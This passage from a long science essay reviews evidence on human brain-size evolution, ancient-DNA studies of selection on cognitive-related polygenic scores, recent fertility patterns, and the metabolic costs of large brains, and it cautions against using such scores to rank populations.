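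Brain size grew in two phases. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combines fourteen earlier studies into a series of 233 skulls, grouped into intervals of 100,000 years. Brain size changed little from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, stayed level until about 700,000 years ago, and then grew again until about 10,000 years ago. Gingerich interprets the level periods as mainly stabilizing selection and the growth as mainly directional selection. Stone tools give some independent support. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben‐Dor and Barkai, 2026) reports that the number of steps in making a tool barely changed until about 600,000 years ago and rose afterwards.

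The second plateau in brain size lasted about 800,000 years, far longer than a population would need to reach a nearby optimum if it had the genetic variation. Brain size then increased again, so whatever had held it steady was not a permanent limit. A long pause is therefore poor evidence that a lineage has reached a ceiling.

Brain size also grew extremely slowly on average. Gingerich's long-term rate is about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation, or about a hundredth of a cubic centimetre at today's brain size. If heritability was one half, the breeder's equation implies that parents' brains were only 0.0002 standard deviations larger than average. Selection is unlikely to have stayed that weak and steady for three million years. It was probably stronger at some times and absent or reversed at others.

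But the pattern depends on the length of the intervals. Gingerich could not distinguish the growth phases from random change when he used intervals of 50,000 years, or the level phases when he used 200,000 years. He chose 100,000 years because that is roughly the error in the dates of the skulls.

### Gradual growth or jumps between species

Selection within populations could have raised average brain size by enlarging brains within species. The average could also have risen because large-brained species outlasted small-brained ones, with little change within each species. The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge favoured the second explanation in 1977.

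Most recent work supports the view that brain size increased within species. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 285 skulls, allowing for body mass and uncertain family trees. Later members of a species tended to have larger brains than earlier ones, and this growth was faster in more recent species. Once the analysis included this growth, the date of a species did not predict its brain size. An earlier study that Ben-Dor and Barkai cite attributed 64 to 88% of the increase to change within lineages. A weakness of the 2024 study is that 184 of its skulls had no body mass estimate of their own, so the researchers drew values at random from the range for the species.

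Tattersall, by contrast, points to repeated periods without change in the record, both within regions and across the Old World, and argues that competition inside populations should have produced smoother growth. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because dating errors of 100,000 years cover about 3,500 generations, long enough for a population to evolve gradually and still appear to jump.

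Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, question whether gradual directional selection played much part. They compared how well six models of evolution fitted the shapes and sizes of 87 fossil and recent skulls. For the line leading to *Homo sapiens*, random drift fitted the main change in braincase shape better than directional selection did, with 96% of the statistical support against 4%. Stasis fitted braincase size best, with 84% of the support.

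Those percentages measure each model's support relative to the other five, not the probability that it is true. The method also reduced the whole line to six groups, which is very few for detecting a weak trend. Braincase size rose until *Homo heidelbergensis*, which lived several hundred thousand years ago, and then fell, so a model of scatter around a fixed average may fit the six points well enough. The study is a good reason not to assume steady selection for larger brains, but it does not outweigh analyses of several hundred separate skulls.

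### The dispute over shrinkage

Human brains may have shrunk in recent millennia. In 2021 DeSilva and three colleagues dated the decline to about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in complex societies could rely on knowledge held by others and so needed less brain tissue.

Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected that 578 of the 987 specimens came from the most recent hundred years and only 23 from the crucial period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. Using averages for each century instead of individual skulls, they found no significant change in brain size over 300,000 years. DeSilva and colleagues replied that this method gives a single skull from one century the same weight as hundreds from another. With a revised dataset, they again found a drop of 100 to 150 cm³, to a present average of about 1,330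 cm³.

The decline is fairly well supported, since the reply cites studies from several continents and comparing ancient with living people does not require finding a turning point. The date of 3,000 years ago is much less certain. Body size also fell, which may explain part of the change.

Neither side of the dispute finds any upward trend in absolute brain volume within *Homo sapiens* before the decline, so by the simplest measure, brains had stopped getting bigger by the time our species appeared. Püschel and colleagues, who adjust for body mass, do find growth within the species.

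### How loosely brain size tracks intelligence

Brain size correlates at about 0.4 with cognitive ability in living people, so it accounts for only about 16% of the variation in ability. Albert Einstein's brain, at about 1,291 cm³ by DeSilva and colleagues' conversion, was slightly smaller than today's average. At the earlier upper estimate of six IQ points per standard deviation of brain size, the recent shrinkage of about one standard deviation would have lowered IQ by six points at most, and better wiring could have more than offset that. Ancient DNA offers a more direct test of recent selection on intelligence.

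Comparisons between species are even harder. Neanderthals had brains as large as those of *Homo sapiens* at the time, and *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered* (2026) estimates that the differences in brain anatomy predict a cognitive difference of at most 0.14 standard deviations, or about two IQ points. *Homo floresiensis* made sophisticated tools with a brain the size of an ape's. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* describes a small brain with evolved features in its frontal cortex, so the brain's organization could change without much growth.

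Brain volume tripled over millions of years, and intelligence almost certainly rose greatly as it did. But intelligence could have kept rising during a pause in brain growth, and a small change in volume is almost no evidence that intelligence rose or fell.

### What drove the growth, and where it should have stopped

Ben-Dor and Barkai propose a useful test for any explanation of brain growth. If a larger brain solved a problem of fixed difficulty and its demands on the body did not fall, growth should have stopped at an optimum. An account of continued growth must therefore explain why the problem kept getting harder and how the body met the demands of the extra tissue.

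Ecological accounts hold that clever foragers ate better because they could track animals, remember where plants grew and extract food that others could not reach. These accounts predict that brain size would level off over evolutionary time, because more skill adds little once foragers find most of the food within reach. It should stop increasing when additional brain tissue uses as much energy as it helps obtain. The optimal brain size would change whenever habitat, prey or tools changed, which fits a record of alternating growth and pauses.

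Comparisons across living animals mostly favour ecological explanations of brain size. Chambers, Heldstab and O’Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found that diet consistently predicted brain size in primates, with some evidence that social life did too, and that home range mattered most in carnivores. For humans, *Collective action and the collaborative brain* describes the ecological evidence as relatively weak. Skull volume in our genus correlates with harsh or variable climate, but the paper gives much more weight to population density.

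Ben-Dor and Barkai favour an ecological account in which food became steadily harder to get. Hunters killed off the largest animals, which breed slowly, and later hunters had to catch smaller, faster ones that yielded less food for the effort. On this account, brain growth should pause whenever the average size of prey holds steady, and end when large prey run out and brains reach the limit of what people can feed. The prediction about pauses is testable because animal bones provide evidence of prey size that is independent of human skulls. They rate this account above its rivals, but only after granting its premise that human hunting drove the decline in prey.

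**Social competition.** The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in 1976 that the hardest problem for apes and early humans was dealing with calculating companions, rather than finding food. The biologist Richard Alexander later proposed that once humans had largely mastered predators and other outside dangers, rival groups of humans became their main threat. Both ideas imply that selection favoured being more intelligent than one's rivals. Each gain in cunning then puts pressure on others to match it, so intelligence keeps rising until the drawbacks of a better brain equal the advantage it gives over rivals. If food then becomes more plentiful, intelligence should start rising again.

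An arms race might explain the faster growth that Püschel and colleagues found in later species, but so could feedback between brains and technology. The 800,000-year pause is harder for an arms race to explain, since the same constraint must have held competitors back for all that time. *Shrunken Social Brains?* raises the further difficulty that brains shrank after farming began, just as people started living in larger groups. Ben-Dor and Barkai point out that evidence from the distant past is also partly circular, because researchers estimate the size of ancient groups from the size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer.

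The psychologist Geoffrey Miller proposed that wit, art and language evolved partly as courtship displays, much like a peacock's tail. Cleverness and a preference for clever partners can increase together, but growth should stop where the harm to survival cancels the gain in mates. That point depends on the strength of the preference, and in mathematical models of this process, a small difference in starting point can determine whether a trait grows or shrinks. Mate choice could therefore explain a plateau at almost any level, which makes the idea hard to test by measuring skulls.

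The Cultural Brain Hypothesis, which Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) turned into a mathematical model, holds that large brains were an advantage because they could store and use a growing body of knowledge, much of it learned from others. If that is right, selection may have favoured good copying over individual ingenuity. Someone who learns how to remove the poison from a root by watching a neighbour gets the same meal as the person who invented the method, without the wasted effort or the risk. Attention, memory and judgement about whom to imitate would then be more useful than a talent for working things out alone.

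Copying is useful only while somebody is still making discoveries, so ingenuity would not disappear. But it could level off early while the group's knowledge continued to increase. Brain growth should stop when that knowledge stops growing, which in these models depends on the population's size and how well connected it is. It should also stop when people can divide the knowledge among themselves, and DeSilva and colleagues' explanation of brain shrinkage relies on this division. Of the four accounts, this one most clearly explains how a species could become vastly more capable without its members becoming much better at solving unfamiliar problems.

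### González-Forero and Gardner's model

In 2018 Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner tried to measure how much these pressures contributed. They modelled females who divide their energy among brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. Part of the brain's energy goes into learning skills, which females use to gain more energy in four kinds of challenge: one female alone against nature, two cooperating against nature, two competing with each other, and two pairs competing. They then calculated how brain and body would evolve for a given mix of challenges.

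In the model, the mix of challenges that best reproduced the brain and body of *Homo sapiens* was 60% ecological, 30% cooperative and 10% competition between groups, with no competition between individuals. For Neanderthals it was 80% ecological and 20% cooperative. These figures are shares of the challenges people faced, not of brain growth. More cooperation makes brains smaller in the model, because each partner can rely on the other's skills. Growth to human size required more ecological challenges and also skills that kept bringing benefits as people learned more. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles interpret these continued benefits as a possible effect of accumulated culture.

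The model reproduces a long childhood and an adolescent period at about the right ages. The modellers did not choose the mix of challenges to produce this result, although they adjusted other settings by hand to match how children grow. The shares are less well supported. The modellers found them by searching for values that matched adult brain and body size, so they were fitting three adjustable numbers to only two measurements per species. No independent record shows how early humans divided their time. The simulated females also reproduce by cloning, which excludes mate choice, and social skill helps them only by bringing in energy, which leaves out much of what Humphrey and Alexander had in mind.

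González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge several mismatches between their model and the fossils. The simulated *Homo heidelbergensis* reaches its final brain size too early, and brain size on the path to *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams. They also caution that the answer from a single model is uncertain. In González-Forero's later version of the model, described in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, large brains evolve as a by-product of selection on fertility.

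The model predicts a plateau for each species, because skills bring diminishing returns and every gram of brain needs energy. It cannot independently explain why the human plateau lies where it does, because the mix of challenges was chosen to match the adult human brain.

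## What ancient DNA shows about selection in the last 10,000 years

Geneticists can test for recent selection on intelligence by measuring how common the variants associated with higher intelligence-test scores today were in people who died thousands of years ago. In the largest study of this kind, Akbari and colleagues found that selection in Europe and the Middle East raised the genetic predictor of these scores during the last 10,000 years. If that predictor tracks intelligence even roughly, selection was not simply keeping intelligence at a fixed optimum.

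### Separating selection from migration

Variants become more or less common for many reasons besides selection. About 4,500 years ago, herders from the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas spread into Europe and contributed 40 to 80% of the DNA of the people who lived there afterwards, which changed the frequency of almost every variant, useful or not. The Harvard geneticist David Reich, whose laboratory ran the study, described how it separates selection from these other causes in a May 2026 interview (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*). The researchers think of ancient West Eurasia as many small populations, each fairly isolated for a few hundred years between migrations. If the same variant rises slightly in Britain during one period of isolation, in Hungary during another and in Italy during a third, selection is a better explanation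 than chance.

The data came from 15,836 ancient West Eurasians and 6,438 modern people. Ancient DNA is full of gaps, which the researchers filled using known patterns in modern genomes. For each of 9.7 million variants, they then fitted the equation

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *α* + *st* + *g*

Here *p* is the variant's frequency in the population a person belonged to, *α* is a constant, *t* is the date in units of two generations, or 58 years, and *g* represents ancestry. The model assumes that people who are closely related across the whole genome tend to have similar values of *g*, so *g* accounts for the change if a variant became common only because people who carried it moved in. The test is whether a selection coefficient *s* other than zero predicts the frequencies better than relatedness alone. With *s* = 1%, the odds of finding the variant grow by about 1% every 58 years, which would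 raise its frequency from 10% to about 38% in 10,000 years.

The raw test gave too many positive results, so the researchers needed a stricter threshold. Variants with stronger signs of selection were more likely to affect some measured trait in living people, and the researchers set the threshold where this likelihood levelled off. They found 479 separate places in the genome that each had a probability above 99% of having been under selection. Even so, directional selection explained only about 2% of all the change in variant frequencies.

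Most variants that affect the brain are too weak to detect one at a time, so the researchers also calculated polygenic scores for every ancient person and fitted a similar equation to the scores. Its slope, *γ*, is the change in the score over 10,000 years, measured in standard deviations among living people. They also ran one test that used only the direction of each variant's effect and another that correlated the variants' effects with their selection coefficients.

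Height shows how much the correction for ancestry matters. Without it, the score for height seemed to change greatly, with a *P* value of 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹. (A *P* value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real trend.) With the correction, the *P* value was 0.21, and the evidence of selection disappeared.

### What rose, and when

The score that predicts results on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years, with a standard error of 0.12. The score for household income rose by 1.12 standard deviations and the score for years of schooling by 0.63. Each result passed all three tests, but the results are not independent, because many of the same variants contribute to all three scores. The signals were spread widely across the genome. Researchers had to remove between 449 and 1,056 locations, depending on the score, before the signal stopped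 being significant.

Most of the rise happened before about 2,000 years ago, and the trend has been close to zero since then. In the interview, Reich gave rounder figures than the paper does. He said selection on the intelligence score was strongest between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, at about two standard deviations per 10,000 years. At that rate, the score would have risen by 0.4 standard deviations in those 2,000 years, more than half of the total rise.

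The fastest rise therefore came thousands of years after farming began. Reich connects it with the Bronze Age, when populations became much denser and people lived closer to their animals. Selection on immunity and metabolism also intensified then. The anthropologist John Hawks had argued almost twenty years before the study that human evolution had recently accelerated, and in *How human evolution has been speeding up* he takes the study as confirmation.

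The researchers found no sign of selection on the genetic predictor of brain volume, although it overlaps somewhat with the predictor of schooling. DeSilva and colleagues suggested that brains shrank because people came to rely on each other's knowledge. If so, the predictors of brain volume and perhaps of test scores should have fallen as societies became more complex. Neither fell, although the predictor of brain volume may be too weak to reveal a modest decline.

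This kind of evidence can easily mislead, as an earlier claim about brain genes shows. In 2005 a team led by the geneticist Bruce Lahn reported that variants of two genes, *ASPM* and microcephalin, had spread rapidly under selection, the *ASPM* variant within roughly the last 6,000 years. Mutations that disable either gene cause people to be born with very small brains, so it seemed possible that selection had recently favoured larger or better ones. But later studies found that people with the supposedly favoured variants had neither larger brains nor higher IQs. Damage to a gene can shrink the brain even if the gene's ordinary variants have no effect on brain size. Other geneticists argued that migration and population growth could have spread the variants without selection.

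### Checks on the signal

Akbari and colleagues worried that their results for behaviour might also come from hidden differences in ancestry. Suppose a variant is more common in northern Europe for historical reasons, and northern Europeans today stay at school longer for social reasons. A study of living Europeans could wrongly count that variant as increasing schooling, and any later spread of northern ancestry would then look like selection for schooling.

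To rule this out, they took the weights for schooling from studies of East Asians, whose history of migration and mixture is unrelated to that of ancient Europe. The variants associated with more schooling in East Asians had also tended to become more common in West Eurasia. The three tests gave *P* values of 7.3 × 10⁻⁵, 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.9 × 10⁻¹². It is very hard to see how an error in the European data could produce that agreement.

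The other check used studies of families. Chance determines which of a parent's variants each child inherits, so comparisons within families separate a variant's direct effect on the child from the effects of ancestry and upbringing. The score for direct effects on schooling rose on all three tests, with *P* values of 0.027, 0.016 and 0.029. Those are modest results in a study that examined dozens of traits this way. The family studies were small, so the signals would likely be weak even if the effect is real.

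Together, these checks make a good case that selection favoured variants associated with more schooling today. The researchers ran the detailed checks on schooling because it had the largest studies, so the checks support the claim about intelligence less directly. When the researchers split the schooling score into a cognitive part and a part for everything else that keeps people in education, both had risen, and the difference between them was not significant.

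### Why a higher score is not a measured rise in ability

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, remarked that a rise of one standard deviation would put the median person of today at the 85th percentile of 10,000 years ago. That is about right for the score, but the score only weakly predicts ability. Lin and Plomin's score predicts 12% of the variation in general ability, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35. With that correlation, a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score predicts an increase of 0.74 × 0.35 × 15, or about 4 IQ points.

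The true change could have been larger or smaller. If selection acted on the tested ability, helpful variants that the score misses should also have become more common. The total change would then be about four times as large, or 16 points, assuming a heritability of one half. If selection acted on another trait that shares many of the same variants, ability might not have changed at all. Both calculations assume that each variant had the same effect in a Bronze Age village as it has in modern Britain, and nobody can test that.

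*Divergence in polygenic score predictions among populations*, by the population geneticist Graham Coop, lists the main problems with applying polygenic scores to other populations. The weights may reflect social differences that happen to follow ancestry. The studies behind the scores miss many variants, and the variants they do find may only lie near the ones that affect the trait. A variant's effect can also depend on the environment, and two groups with identical genes can still differ in a trait because they live differently.

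*Polygenic score accuracy in ancient samples* (2022) warns that polygenic scores may also miss some of the variants that mattered in an ancient population. A variant's contribution to the variation in a trait is proportional to *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), where *a* is its effect and *p* its frequency. If a variant was common 10,000 years ago but has since disappeared, *p* is zero today and no modern study can detect it. This is probably a minor problem over 10,000 years, though, because in a population of 10,000 breeding adults, chance alone would remove only about 2% of the genetic variation in that time.

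A more serious problem is that a variant's effects can change. *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability* (Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna, 2021) argues that culture can hide, expose or reverse a variant's effect, so an estimate of that effect applies to one society at one time. For example, a variant that makes children more willing to sit still might add a year of schooling in a society with classrooms but not help a shepherd.

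Schooling, income and test scores did not exist for most of the period Akbari and colleagues studied, so they can only stand in for whatever selection favoured. The variants that raise the three scores overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so part of the rise could be a by-product of selection on metabolism. Reich suggests that the common factor might be something like executive function or a willingness to defer gratification. He points out that the schooling score is closely related to the age at which women have their first child, and says that the signal for schooling disappears after controlling for that age.

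The Broad Institute's announcement, *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, says the findings do not mean that Europeans evolved to be smarter. The data do not establish that they did, but an increase in some cognitive abilities remains possible, and perhaps likely, given how consistently the variants moved in one direction.

None of this supports a ranking of living populations. The method removes differences between populations before it looks for a trend, so the rise is relative to each region's own past, not to people elsewhere. Before this correction, according to Reich, European hunter-gatherers scored three standard deviations below the modern mean, while early farmers were about level with it. But the same differences in ancestry made height appear to be under selection, and scores are least reliable when applied to groups that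 differ so much in ancestry and way of life.

Some writers have nevertheless treated the gap as a measured difference in intelligence. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) quotes one who concluded, nine days after an early version of the study appeared, that the hunter-gatherers were "much duller than the farmers." A rise in West Eurasia also does not imply that there was none elsewhere. Researchers have not yet applied the method to ancient DNA from other regions, and Reich expects them to find that diverse human groups faced some of the same selection pressures.

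### The reversal in recent births

Evidence from recorded births is easier to interpret, because researchers can count how many children people with different scores had. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, studied 109,120 Icelanders and found that those with higher schooling scores had fewer children, mainly because they started families later. The effect was stronger in women. It remained after the researchers accounted for how much schooling people had actually received, so time in education did not fully explain it.

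The average schooling score among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990 fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. This is about sixteen times as fast as the score rose on average over the previous 10,000 years. If the decline continued at this rate, it would cancel that entire rise in a little over 600 years.

*Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) found selection in the same direction in Britain. Among 409,629 people, genetic scores that predict higher earnings, more education and better health predicted fewer children. The pattern was similar in their parents' generation. It was strongest among people with low incomes and little education, and reversed among people who became parents later.

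They explain these differences with the economics of having children. Higher pay makes children easier to afford, but parents who take time off work to look after them also lose more income. If the lost income matters more, people who can earn more will have fewer children. In their model, this happens mainly among people on low incomes, while the two effects roughly balance at higher incomes. So the same variants can raise or lower fertility depending on wages, childcare and the age at which people start a family.

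Estonian records suggest that the direction of selection can also differ between the sexes. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (Meitern and Hõrak, 2025) covers people born between 1925 and 1977 and uses their actual education instead of a genetic score. Women with only primary education had the most children throughout, but among men born since the 1950s, those with higher education generally had the most. The result for men may be exaggerated because the register misses some fathers, who may more often be men with little schooling.

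### A peak that moved

The rise in the score in ancient DNA seems at first to refute the idea that human intelligence was at a peak of fitness. If selection had held the average at a fixed optimum, the score might have drifted, but it would not have risen in many separate populations. But the population cannot simply have been climbing towards an old peak that it had not yet reached. Even mild stabilizing selection would close most of such a gap within a hundred generations, and *Homo sapiens* had existed for roughly 10,000 generations before farming began.

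An optimum that moved fits the evidence better. New ways of living could have changed which level of a trait left the most descendants, and the population would then have evolved towards that level. Akbari and colleagues cite theoretical work implying that a population moves towards a new optimum over about 100 generations, after which stabilizing selection takes over. The fastest part of the rise lasted about 2,000 years, or 70 generations, and then the trend disappeared. The fall in Iceland suggests that the optimum has since moved downwards.

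The rest of the genome also points to selection that changes with conditions. If selection as widespread as that of the last 10,000 years had continued steadily for tens of thousands of years, separate human populations should differ completely at many variants, but they do so at hardly any. The simplest explanation is that variants were favoured at some times and not at others, and Akbari and colleagues saw this directly in a few cases. For example, one variant that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis rose to a frequency of about 9% before falling to 3% in the last 3,000 years.

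This evidence counts against the idea that intelligence was rising steadily and only needed more time, because in West Eurasia the rise stopped about 2,000 years ago, although plenty of genetic variation remained for selection to act on. The rise is also some evidence that people 10,000 years ago had not reached a genetic limit. But if selection favoured patience or a healthier metabolism rather than intelligence itself, the rise reveals little about the optimum for intelligence. Data from one region over 10,000 years also cannot show what kept intelligence from rising during the hundreds of thousands of years before.

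### Reich's answer

Patel asked Reich why evolution had not already maximized something as useful as intelligence. Reich first answered that modern societies value intelligence unusually highly, while the Bible and Homer praise strength, courage, beauty or devotion. Patel objected that parts of the Bible date from the period when selection on the score was strongest. The objection is sound, and what people admire is also poor evidence of what helped them leave descendants.

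Reich's main suggestion was that both ends of the range have advantages. People can have many children and invest little in each, or have fewer and invest more. The variants behind the schooling score may push people towards the second strategy, which would be better when children need a lot of support to survive and worse in times of plenty. He similarly suggested that milder forms of the tendencies seen in schizophrenia and bipolar disorder might have helped people in societies that valued visions or unusual creativity. He described all this as speculation.

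The idea of two family strategies explains well why the same variants could become more common in the Bronze Age and less common in modern Iceland. It explains less about the overall level of human intelligence, because it concerns how people divide their effort among children. A mutation that improved reasoning without delaying parenthood would not be subject to that trade-off.

Reich does not think humans are near a genetic limit. He agreed with Patel that there is "more room at the top" for intelligence, as there is for height, and said the average would very probably shift if selection acted on it. He also thought pushing any trait to an extreme would probably have serious drawbacks, though he did not say what they would be for intelligence. When Patel said that AI systems, unlike humans, need no immune system, Reich added that they also have plenty of energy available.

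## What a larger brain cost in energy, childbirth and childhood

Energy use is the easiest to measure of the drawbacks that might have kept human brains from growing further. The adult human brain uses about 20% of the energy the body spends at rest. *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons* (Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel, 2012) puts the share in other primates at about 9%. Older measurements, which the anthropologist Leslie Aiello reproduces in *Brains and guts in human evolution*, put the human share at 16%, or 14.6 of the 90.6 watts that a 65-kilogram man uses at rest. His brain uses about 300 kilocalories a day, slightly more than his muscles, which weigh about twenty times as much.

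Children's brains use a far larger share of the body's energy than adults' brains do. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues, 2014) combined PET measurements of glucose uptake with MRI measurements of brain volume. At birth, the brain's glucose use was equivalent to 52.5% of the body's resting energy use in boys and 59.8% in girls. The brain is largest relative to the body at birth, but its share of resting energy use peaks later in childhood, at 66.3% in boys and 65.0% in girls. At the peak, the brain's share is still about 43% when the total includes the energy children spend on movement and growth. *From fossils to mind* links this high demand to the age at which neurons form connections fastest.

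### Where the energy came from

An animal that evolves a larger brain must either take in more energy or use less for something else. Aiello and Peter Wheeler argued in 1995 that human ancestors used less for digestion. Their expensive-tissue hypothesis was meant to explain why people seemed to have an ordinary resting metabolism for mammals of their weight, although their brains were about a kilogram heavier than expected. Compared with a typical primate of the same weight, a person has 850 grams more brain and 781 grams less gut. Brain tissue uses 11.2 watts per kilogram and gut tissue 12.2, so the extra brain uses about 9.5 watts and the smaller gut saves almost exactly that amount. Saving the same energy on muscle would have meant replacing 70% of it with tissue that used no energy.

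Among 18 primate species, those with large brains for their body weight also tended to have small guts, with a correlation of −0.69. A small gut can handle only food that is easy to digest, so Aiello concluded that a richer diet, with more meat, allowed brains to grow. She left open what made larger brains useful.

*Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* (Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler, 2011) found evidence against the hypothesis in a larger comparison of 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. After the researchers accounted for body weight without fat, species with larger brains did not have smaller guts or less of any other energy-intensive organ, but they did have less fat. The researchers suggest that a large brain and a store of fat are alternative protections against starvation, although humans have both. The human gut is still unusually small, so a reduction in gut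 size may have helped meet the brain's energy needs in our own lineage, but this is not a general rule among mammals.

The original puzzle has also weakened, because human metabolism turns out to be unusually fast. After adjustment for body size and activity, people use about 400 kcal a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans. Much of the difference is in resting metabolism. *Metabolic scaling, energy allocation tradeoffs, and the evolution of humans’ unique metabolism* (Yegian, Heymsfield and colleagues, 2024) also reports exceptionally high human rates, both at rest and in activity. By Aiello's figures, the additional 850 grams of brain use about 200 kcal a day, so an extra 400 would cover that and leave about 200 for other purposes, such as having children more often. Human ancestors therefore seem to have supported larger brains mainly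 by obtaining more food.

More food usually takes more time to find and eat. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel calculated how many neurons a primate can support on raw food by setting its daily energy intake equal to its daily needs:

25.4 *H M*⁰·⁵²⁶ = 70 *M*⁰·⁷⁵ + 6*N*

Here *H* is hours of feeding per day, *M* is body mass in kilograms and *N* is the number of neurons in billions. The left side is energy intake, estimated from 11 living species. The right side adds the body's needs to the brain's, which are 6 kcal a day for each billion neurons. Because the body's needs rise faster with weight than intake does, a large primate runs out of feeding time. Great apes seldom feed for more than eight hours a day, which would support at most 53 billion neurons, and only in a body of 24 kilograms or less. A person, with about 86 billion neurons, would need more than nine hours. The researchers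 infer that *Homo erectus* probably escaped this limit by cooking, which makes more of the energy in food available. They also note that orangutans in Borneo, where food is poorer, have smaller braincases than those in Sumatra.

*Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* objects that the intake formula comes from primates that live mostly on plants and fruit. Early humans who ate more meat and fat could have obtained more energy per hour, and the supposed limit depends heavily on that rate. The fixed figure for energy use per neuron is also only an average. According to *From fossils to mind*, the cerebral cortex has about 20% of the brain's neurons and uses nearly 60% of its energy, while the cerebellum has about 80% of the neurons and uses 10%. A neuron in the cortex therefore uses, on average, about 24 times as much energy as one in the cerebellum.

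Even if the formula is right, it doesn't put a ceiling at the human level. Gorillas sometimes feed for ten hours a day, and a 64-kilogram primate that fed for that long could support 113 billion neurons, about 30% more than people have. The calculation does show that an ape living on raw plants would have great difficulty supporting a human brain.

### The birth canal and the mother's metabolism

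The obstetrical dilemma is a proposed conflict between walking upright and giving birth to babies with large heads. Efficient walking is supposed to favour a narrow pelvis, while a large head needs a wide birth canal. In the traditional version, human ancestors resolved the conflict by giving birth early, which is why human babies are so helpless. A human newborn has at most 30% of its adult brain mass, compared with 40 to 65% in the great apes.

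*There is an obstetrical dilemma* defends the basic conflict but rejects the idea that humans are born early. Human pregnancy is as long as expected for a primate of our size, and the newborn's brain is at least as large as expected. The newborn's brain is a low percentage of adult brain size because the adult brain is so large.

The rival account, the "energetics of gestation and growth" hypothesis, holds that birth comes when the fetus needs more energy than the mother can supply. It puts her limit at about 2.1 times her resting metabolism outside pregnancy and breastfeeding. Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023), in *Take it to the limit*, object that this threshold rests on one small study. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* adds that mothers' sustained energy use peaks during breastfeeding. If they can use more energy then, it is hard to see why a general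 metabolic limit would end pregnancy.

But energy does seem to have some influence on when birth happens. *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth* notes that twins arrive earlier and lighter than single babies, and triplets earlier and lighter still, even though the birth canal could easily fit a larger baby. Women who were underweight before pregnancy are also more likely to give birth early. A crowded womb might explain the early births of twins and triplets, but not those to underweight mothers. Most likely, the pelvis limits the baby's size, and the mother's energy supply often brings on birth before the baby reaches that limit.

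Neither account explains well why adult brains stopped getting larger. At least 70% of brain growth takes place after birth, so a larger adult brain does not require a larger newborn head. Even a 10% larger newborn brain would make the head only about 3% wider, because volume increases with the cube of width. On a head 9.5 centimetres across, that is 3 millimetres. In a tight birth canal, that difference could be fatal without surgery, so selection would favour moving brain growth into childhood, where it has other disadvantages.

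### Slow growth in childhood

Human children grow very slowly for apes. Kuzawa and colleagues found that children's weight gain slows in proportion as the brain's share of the body's energy rises after birth. Weight gain is slowest at about the age when that share peaks, then speeds up as the share declines towards puberty. The researchers explain in Northwestern University's *A long childhood feeds the hungry human brain* (2014) that humans evolved to grow slowly to free energy for the brain.

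The two curves match strikingly, but both plot averages by age, and many other things also change as children get older. Growing slowly saves little energy directly. A child who gains 2 kilograms a year adds about 5.5 grams of tissue a day, which would contain only about 50 kcal if all of it were fat. Slow growth probably saves more by keeping children small for years, since a lighter body takes less energy to maintain and move.

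Later maturity may have reduced fitness even more. A child who matures later is small, vulnerable and dependent for longer, and so is more likely to die before having children. Suppose 1% of older children died each year in the ancestral environment. A variant that enlarged the brain but delayed adulthood by one year would then reduce the number of carriers who reached adulthood by 1%, and would need to raise fitness by at least that much in some other way to compensate. That 1% is slightly more than the typical selection coefficient among the best-supported cases of selection in ancient DNA.

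Mothers also had to support several slow-growing children at once or wait longer between births. Isler and van Schaik, in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, suggest that primates may differ in brain size mostly because some species are better able to avoid such burdens. If intelligence is useful to nearly every primate, the largest brains will evolve in the species best able to support them. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* argues that humans gained this advantage early by sharing childcare. A mother with help could raise a slow-growing child without giving up as many later ones.

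### Animals bred for larger brains or better learning

Breeding experiments can isolate the effects of a large brain, because researchers change the brain and then observe what else changes. This is hard to do by comparing species, which also differ in the rest of their way of life. The experiments also help to test the Algernon argument.

The best-known experiment used guppies, which are small tropical fish. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers started with three populations of 75 pairs and bred a large-brained and a small-brained line from each. Weighing a brain meant killing the fish, so the researchers let each pair breed first. They then kept the offspring of the pairs with the largest or smallest brains for their body length.

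After two generations, the large-brained lines had brains 9% larger than those of the small-brained lines. The large-brained females had guts 8% smaller, and the males 20% smaller. Scientific American reports that the large-brained lines had 19% fewer offspring.

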